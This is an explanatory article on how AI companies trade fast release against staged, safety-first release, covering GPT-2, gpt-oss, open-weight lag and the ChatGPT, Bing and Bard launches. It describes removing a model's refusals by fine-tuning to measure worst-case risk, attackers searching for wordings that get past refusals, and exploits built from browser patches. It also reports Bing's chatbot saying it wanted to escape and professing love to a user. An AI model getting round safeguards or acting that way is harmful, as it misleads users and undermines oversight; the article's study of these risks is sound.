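# Fast product iteration and safety-first release in AI companies

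## How technology companies ship software, and what staged release of AI means

Fast product iteration means releasing software early, watching how people use it and fixing its faults afterwards. Most internet companies work this way. Safety-first release means delaying or restricting a product until the company has checked it for serious harm, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. AI companies came out of the software industry and adopted its practices. Since 2019, however, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for months, some of them have also delayed, staged or restricted models that they judged risky. A company that waits loses users, revenue and knowledge of how people use its model, but if it ships early, it may learn of a danger only after people have been hurt.

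### The fast-iteration method

Big software releases used to be rare and risky. Gene Kim, a co-founder of the research group DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that teams dared to deploy only about once a year. He writes that these deployments could take hundreds of manual steps and often still led to chaos.

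An online shop adding a new checkout page illustrates the approach that replaced this. Its engineers first build a minimum viable product, the smallest version that real customers can use, such as a page that accepts one kind of card in one country. They improve it by continuous deployment, in which each finished change goes straight into the live service if it passes automated tests. Amazon, by Kim's account, reached 136,000 deployments a day in 2015. The new page goes first to a small share of customers, say 1 percent, while monitoring software compares their crashes and loading times with everyone else's. The shop then runs an A/B test, giving the old page to one random group and the new page to another, and counts how many people in each complete a purchase. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the page. If the new page does well, the engineers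 widen the release until everyone has it. If errors jump, they do a rollback, which withdraws the update and restores the earlier version, within minutes if all goes well.

*The Lean Startup* (2011), by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, gave the method its best-known theory. Ries argued that new companies often fail because they spend months on a product that nobody wants, so they should run quick loops of building, measuring and learning, and treat each release as a test of their guesses. The method's slogan, "Move fast and break things", came from Facebook, where it was an internal motto. Mark Zuckerberg explained it to investors in a 2012 letter: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Two years later he replaced it with a line about moving fast with stable infrastructure, because fixing bugs was slowing the company down. Both men were concerned with wasted time,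 not with dangerous products.

### The evidence from software teams

The best evidence that shipping faster doesn't mean more breakage comes from DORA, which has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018 and surveyed software teams every year from 2014 to 2025. Its best-known finding is that teams that shipped more often also tended to have fewer failures. The usual explanation is that teams that ship daily ship small changes, which engineers can test, diagnose and reverse far more easily than six months of work at once.

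For the 2025 edition, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July and gathered more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Three of its measures concern throughput: how often a team deploys, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team needs to recover from a failed deployment. Two concern instability: the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned repairs.

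The answers varied widely. About 23 percent of respondents deployed at least once a day, and about 24 percent less than once a month. Only 17 percent put their failure rate at 4 percent or lower, while 38 percent put it above 16 percent. Just over half usually recovered from a failure within a day, but roughly one in six needed a week or more. Even in ordinary software, then, failed releases are common and recovery often takes more than a day.

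DORA then sorted the respondents' teams into seven clusters, using speed, stability and other factors such as burnout. Two clusters, each with 20 percent of respondents, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between the two is a "myth". That goes further than the data allow. The clusters are good evidence that a team can have both, but weak evidence that a slow team would break less if it sped up, since thorough automated testing could produce both. Another 15 percent of respondents were in a slow but stable cluster. DORA uses one cluster to warn against "speed without stability", yet describes that cluster as having low throughput. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) also points out that the clusters change from year to year, which makes trends hard to track.

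In DORA's 2025 survey, greater use of AI went with higher throughput but also with higher instability. DORA interprets this as a sign that teams have adapted for speed while their underlying systems have not yet caught up. Ninety percent of respondents used AI at work and more than 80 percent believed it had raised their productivity, though 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it produced. A year earlier, DORA had also linked AI to lower stability, but throughput was lower too. Each 25 percent rise in AI adoption went with 7.2 percent lower stability and 1.5 percent lower throughput, TechTarget reported. The two years' figures are not directly comparable, because DORA switched to measuring effects in standard deviations in 2025. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was definite but not huge.

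These are all survey answers, and people judge their own productivity badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20 percent slower. Its follow-up with newer tools gave no reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the follow-up results probably understate the speed-up.

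The 2025 edition is still the latest, because DORA announced in September 2026 that it would run no survey that year. Circei (2026) defends the decision in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, arguing that a yearly survey cannot keep up with AI, though he runs a company that sells engineering metrics and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. The 2025 data have aged, since 61 percent of respondents in mid-2025 had never used an AI agent that changes code without direct oversight. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Spotify's monthly number more than doubled, and the company had to revise its testing and its capacity to roll back changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A survey report from the toolmaker JetBrains also found pressure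 on reviewers and concern about reliability, according to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026). Counts of merged changes don't show how many failed, so it is still unclear whether fast, AI-written software has become more stable since 2025.

### What the method takes for granted

Fast iteration works well when faults show up quickly, each one does little harm, the company can undo the release, and the people harmed are mostly users who can complain. A broken checkout page meets all four conditions. Sales dip within the hour, customers lose no more than a purchase, the company restores the old page, and customers write in to complain. Many chatbot faults, such as a clumsy tone or a bad recipe, meet them too.

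A powerful AI model can break any of these assumptions, depending on what it can do and how the company releases it.

Faults may stay hidden because developers do not know everything their own model can do. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that models can acquire abilities nobody specifically trained them for, and that some of these are discovered only when a large and varied public finds new uses. Irene Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that harm can also be hard to trace to a particular system. For example, the victim of a well-written phishing email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

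The harm may also be large. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network or build a biological weapon, a single session can do damage that a later update can't undo.

Whether a company can undo a release depends mostly on who holds the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot retrieve what the model has already given out. If the weights are open, anyone can copy, run and alter them, and the company cannot undo the release. Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a separate risk, and it applies equally to weights that leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

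User complaints can miss the harm from fraud or faked sexual images because the victims are often not users of the model. The fraudster is a user, so an A/B test counts him as a satisfied customer.

### How a trial misses a rare fault

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a limited trial can go. Suppose that a fault strikes a share *p* of sessions at random, and that a company observes *n* sessions before full release. Each session passes without the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is about e^(−*pn*). The product *pn* is the number of faults that the company should expect to see. For a trial of 100,000 sessions, and a service that will later handle 10 million sessions a day, the formula gives:

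| Fault strikes | Expected in trial (*pn*) | Chance of missing it | Expected per day after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 99% | 1 |

The trial will almost certainly catch the most common of these faults and miss the rarest, which will then occur about once a day in public use. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing that rarest fault at least once, the company would need about 3/*p* sessions, or 30 million, which is three days of public use. If the fault is only a nuisance, public release is the easiest way to find it, and the company should go ahead. If one occurrence could be a disaster, the company has to avoid finding it that way.

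The formula also overstates a trial's chance of revealing a fault, because it assumes that somebody recognises the fault whenever it occurs. If the company notices only one occurrence in ten, the expected number of sightings of the 1-in-10,000 fault falls from 10 to 1, and the chance of missing it rises to 37 percent.

It also treats sessions as random draws, but attackers do not behave randomly. A small trial may include no skilled attackers. After release, one can spend weeks looking for a wording that gets past a model's refusals, then use it repeatedly or post it online, so that a fault too rare to appear in the trial quickly becomes common. Testing more ordinary sessions helps little, so developers rely on red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A single exercise may take several experts hundreds of hours, according to Gipiškis and colleagues.

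### Staged release and the range of options

Staged release means making a model available in steps (by size, by group of users or by capability), with time between steps to look for harm. It resembles the shop's release to 1 percent of its customers, but it is much slower. The shop can read its crash counts within hours, while Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Gipiškis and colleagues describe two common forms. A developer can host the model on its own servers, where it is easy to update or withdraw, and gradually extend access beyond a few chosen businesses. Or it can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, once it is confident that the risk is minimal.

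Iterative deployment means releasing successive models widely and learning from how people use them. OpenAI has championed it as a safety method in itself. A company can combine it with staged release by releasing each model in stages. But staged release limits who can use a new model while its risks are uncertain, whereas iterative deployment depends on many people using it.

Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. She arranged the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Her examples date from 2018 to 2022, and she placed each system by how its developer first released it.

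| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, perhaps not even news that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher | Only the developer can study it |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows in steps | GPT-2 | Leaks between steps |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Little scope for outside research |
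| Cloud or API | A connection through which other programs can query the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 | The developer still decides what outsiders can examine |
| Downloadable | The model itself, without some components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B | Misuse is hard to track, and users can remove filters |
| Fully open | Every component, for everyone | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Controls are hard to enforce |

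A developer also chooses whether to screen users at the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels. Under trusted access, only vetted people or organisations can use a model or its riskier abilities. General availability means that any customer can get the model without individual approval. Screening works better for a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can revoke access, than for a downloaded model, which users can pass on to colleagues. Even on a server, screening is imperfect because users share passwords and screens.

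Solaiman sees risks at the closed end of the line too. Keeping models closed leaves a few rich companies with power over the technology and over what counts as acceptable output, whereas openness lets outsiders audit a model and find its biases. In her data, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, and more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The line measures only outsiders' access, so a model in internal deployment, which a developer's own staff use before or without any public release, counts as fully closed however heavily they use it.

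One developer's caution has a limited effect. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if several companies have equally capable models and only one releases its model without restrictions, malicious users can use that one. A company that holds back may bear the full commercial cost of waiting and prevent little harm.

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks, policies meant to settle in advance which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must have stronger protections in place. The protections include safeguards such as trained refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring of use. Developers report a model's capabilities, tests and risks in a system card,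 which they usually publish on the day of release.

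## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: publishing model weights that cannot be recalled

None of these frameworks existed in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a research lab without a commercial product, announced GPT-2. It had trained this language model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, GPT-2 could continue for a page in a matching style, but far from reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and mentioned stories in which fires burned under water. OpenAI nevertheless published only the smallest version of the model.

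### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would make it cheaper and let them do more of it. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that its decision would at first limit how many organisations did so and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

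In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In a May update, it said it would release the larger versions step by step, with pauses to give people time to examine each model, debate its effects on society and see the consequences of its release.

| 2019 | Version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
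| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a stronger detector |

While the larger versions of GPT-2 were still private, OpenAI shared them with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

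### What the waiting time produced

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran several rounds of surveys on the credibility of GPT-2 articles. In an early round, a person picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles.

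*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the final report on the release, describes the last round, which had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

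The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. The significant jump was from 355 million parameters to 774 million, a version OpenAI had already published in August. The full model's best stories did somewhat better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said in their comments that a machine might have written it.

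These numbers are useful, but all the stories started from one sentence about one foreign-policy event. Kreps and McCain also tested the versions one after another, so differences between the groups of readers may explain part of the gaps between versions. Readers may also find a story credible without changing their minds.

OpenAI's simple detector, which counted words and word pairs, correctly classified 88 percent of texts for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 percent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. A stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95 percent on the largest version. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 percent or more. An example shows why 95 percent could be too low. Suppose that one forum post in a hundred is synthetic and that the detector is right 95 percent of the time on both synthetic and human posts. Among 10,000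 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

A determined user could lower the detectors' accuracy. Detectors trained on text generated with one setting sometimes did no better than chance on text generated with another. Short texts were also harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90 percent only at around 70 words. OpenAI published the stronger detector anyway, though it conceded that this would help people evade it.

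Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected manifestos, speeches and books from white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists, then further trained, or fine-tuned, a separate copy of the model on each ideology's texts. They gave each copy the same opening phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, generated about 50 texts, and compared their vocabulary and topics with those of the sources. The copies learned each ideology's vocabulary quickly, with occasional lapses. For instance, one text from the white supremacist copy contained several lines against Christianity before returning to its theme.

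Fine-tuning also prevented most detection by GROVER, a rival system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. GROVER still labelled nearly all human text correctly, so the Middlebury team argued that a network would merit suspicion if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged. That argument holds only if the false-alarm rate is well below one percent, which their small sample could not establish. The experiment showed that adapting the model was easy, but it did not test whether the output would recruit anyone or give extremists much that they could not get by copying an existing manifesto.

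OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Its staff watched forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or large-scale use. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method could not detect skilled and secretive groups such as state agencies, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

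### The objections

Critics suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of hyping its model, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the refusal to publish drew even more attention than the quality of the model's writing. Solaiman and colleagues believe that the press coverage led to the talk of misuse on forums, which would mean that OpenAI's warning got some people interested in misusing the model.

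Withholding the weights also hindered outside research. Under the template contract, which OpenAI published for other labs to copy, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and only four institutions had one. The GROVER team argued from its own results that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, and that developers should therefore release large models. OpenAI's results with a detector built on a different kind of model partly contradicted this. But OpenAI could make that comparison because it had the weights, while most other researchers had only the smaller versions or samples.

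The most damaging objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could replicate it, because they soon did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs in August, partly to prove that they could. Anyone could then download something close to the full model, which OpenAI had kept private for about six months. The blogger dynomight argues that keeping a model's details secret does little, because rivals learn from a public demonstration that the goal is within reach. By 2024, a model of this class cost about $20 to train from scratch, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

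Other developers had released larger language models before November, so the final months of waiting did not keep large models from the public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to offer "a test case of a full staged release process" for developers of more powerful models. It could cite some developers who had followed its example. The GROVER team also released its model in steps, Hugging Face held back a large version of a chatbot, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released its text generator only at the size of models already public.

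### What the GPT-2 episode could show

We can't tell from the lack of misuse whether staged release worked. OpenAI searched for misuse while the full model was still private, so it was mostly looking at weaker versions, and it had no similar model that had been released immediately to compare with GPT-2. The most likely reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 was not much use to spammers. A person had to sort and correct its output, and might as well have written the message themselves. The Brown replica supports this explanation, since it was available from August and in November Solaiman and colleagues still reported no significant move towards misuse.

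The GPT-2 episode was a better test of the procedure. Nine months gave outsiders enough time to measure the credibility of the model's output, adapt the model for propaganda and test detectors. OpenAI published results unfavorable to its product, but none of them delayed a release. It had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but did not specify what credibility score or detection rate would do so. It treated the small rise in credibility as a reason to go ahead and the weak detection as a problem for further research. Solaiman and colleagues found the risks and benefits hard to weigh before publication and called for a more principled way to decide, which capability thresholds later attempted to provide.

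Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI had used the model to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. He compared the mistake to a trader correctly predicting where a market will go but not when. The comparison seems fair, because the fears about cheap synthetic text were reasonable but fit later models better than GPT-2. Critics of AI companies have since used the case as a standard example of a false alarm, most recently when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

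### The delays to gpt-oss

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no language-model weights for more than five years. It ran GPT-3 and its successors on its own servers. It next published weights on 5 August 2025, for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

The gpt-oss weights came out later than planned. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the release would not happen that month because the research team had found something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again and gave no new date. OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and Altman pointed out that nobody can recall weights once they are released. The second delay lasted about three weeks.

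The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish weights also lose the means to detect misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Anyone can alter the model too, so OpenAI had to judge gpt-oss by what others could turn it into.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

OpenAI attacked its own model before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of open models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are little guide to what an attacker could do by retraining the model. So they carried out what they call malicious fine-tuning on the larger gpt-oss model and measured what it could do.

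OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to train gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to zero. The model kept its general abilities. OpenAI's safety training would therefore not stop a capable attacker.

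They then trained the model in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist questions, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. They compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

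OpenAI assessed the risk against the "High" standard in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a retrained gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would also be below High.

In biology, the retraining helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others, and it fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

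The retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model stayed below o3 on every test, and no model, including o3, could get through the simulated computer networks without hints. It mostly failed at ordinary agent work, losing time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches. More attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker on a live network would probably set off alarms long before that, but one searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts.

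OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, hoping to weaken the model in that field. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar closed model without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology, so this mild filtering had added little safety.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. General benchmarks also suggest that gpt-oss was not a large advance over other open models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gives gpt-oss-120b 141 points, DeepSeek R1 142 and the July 2025 version of Qwen 3 Thinking 146, with overlapping margins of error.

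### The limits of the method

The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals, and OpenAI had outside groups, including SecureBio and METR, comment on it. Its comparison with open rivals is also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models for harm. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

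The worst-case estimate is weaker, because someone else may find a worse case. The training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. An attacker could add back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins that measure single steps of an attack, and some had wide margins of error. Above all, Wallace and colleagues measured what one team could get out of the model in the summer of 2025. The weights stay available while training methods and tools improve, so an estimate made before release may not hold a few years later.

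If developers judge each release only by the risk it adds, open models can become very dangerous through a series of small steps. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, the day Altman announced the second delay, and Alibaba published the new Qwen model two weeks later. Every such release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less risky. OpenAI had also judged GPT-2 against what was already public in 2019, when the full model seemed acceptable because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

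### How much time withholding can buy

In 2019, students at Brown University took about six months to match GPT-2. The comparable figure today is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated the lag in May 2026. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which no model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because it treats models as level if the difference between them could be statistical noise. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the comparison leaves out unreleased models, which sometimes include the leading companies' best.

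Estimates for hacking ability are similar. In July 2026 AISI reported that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The leading open model then was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on long simulated attacks against whole networks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the gap has widened again.

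A company that withholds a model today can therefore expect to keep its abilities from becoming widely available for roughly half a year. The delay could be longer, because a lag counted from public release leaves out the months when only the company has the model. Withholding the model may also slow rivals that would have trained on its answers. But the delay could be much shorter if another closed developer releases an equally capable model. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It describes the lag as preparation time, which is useful only if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses.

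Developers of open models have begun to release their models in stages. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model before Z.ai published the weights under a licence with few restrictions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by publicly warning about open models with such skills.

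Defenders of open weights reply that the same models help the people under attack. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems able to stop one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An Epoch AI experiment published on 29 October gives his point some support. Researchers gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

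## ChatGPT, Bing and Bard: how one launch changed rivals' plans

In the autumn of 2022, two of OpenAI's rivals had working chatbots but had chosen to wait before releasing them to the public. Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, had an early version of Claude. By the end of March 2023, both were offering chatbots to outside users.

### Two chatbots that stayed in-house

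At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo reported that such mistakes could also damage trust in Google's other products, whereas a start-up had little to lose. Dean added that Google did want to put language models into real products, according to Entrepreneur.

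Google's reasons for waiting were largely commercial and depended on what competitors were doing. Waiting protected its reputation only as long as nobody thought the company was falling behind.

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it had put safety research ahead of public release and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models narrowed. It also generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it wanted to avoid speeding up the field.

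Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a blunter explanation on a podcast in February 2026. He said the company had held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. The two explanations are compatible, but Amodei gave his after ChatGPT had started a race, when it looked wise to have feared one.

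Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that praised Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a "costly signal", meaning that Anthropic had given up something valuable to show that it would not cut corners. The delay did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT first. The paper contrasted the two companies' decisions, and Altman reportedly took offence.

### A research preview

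OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", an unfinished product released partly to learn from users. The company did not expect many users. Willison (2023) quotes an account in *The Atlantic* that says many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Some who knew had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

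The betting pool is one employee's anecdote, but it bears on whether a company can release AI in small steps. OpenAI knew roughly how capable the model was because it already offered similar models through its programming interface. But it misjudged how many people would want a chatbot, and safety staff who had not heard about the launch could hardly have prepared for ten times the highest guess. Karen Hao, one of the article's reporters, traced the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him, to this launch. She told Tech Policy Press that there had always been drama at the company, but that the stakes had been lower before ChatGPT.

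### Google's alarm and Microsoft's chatbot

Google's executives declared a "Code Red" in December 2022 and told staff to focus on AI. The race soon made it harder for Google's researchers to publish, according to the news report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Work on large language models could need repeated reviews by senior staff, and Dean announced wider restrictions on publishing at a quarterly meeting. Many employees welcomed the restrictions, including one who said "OpenAI was beating us at our own game."

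On 7 February 2023, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a chance to challenge Google in search. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told The Verge that day, in an interview quoted in *Code Red*, an online history by Neuron Makers.

Microsoft at first gave access to only a limited group of users, but they still exposed a serious fault. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Other users reported hostile replies. Since the worst behaviour came late in long conversations, Microsoft limited them to five turns. This kept users out of the long conversations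 where the fault appeared, but did not remove it from the model.

Users in India had encountered the problem months before a small group found it and Microsoft limited it within days, so the episode is weaker evidence for early release than it first appears. Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India in November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor found that one user had written on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what product they were talking about. The trial had exposed the fault, but the complaints either did not reach the people planning the launch or did not change their minds.

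### Bard

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. Its promotional material included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. At a meeting on 2 March, employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list.

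Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar" and urged Google not to launch it. Some had received dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. Pichai and Dean had given this kind of error as a reason for caution in December, and Google had not solved the problem in the three months that followed. But ChatGPT had made waiting riskier, so Google hurried, which damaged the reputation it had been worried about.

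### The months of testing before GPT-4

OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after what it described as more than six months of work on safety. It invited more than 50 outside experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. OpenAI found that GPT-4 without its safeguards could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities than earlier models. With access to outside data, it could help identify private individuals. It could also make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper, though it was not vastly better at hacking than its predecessors.

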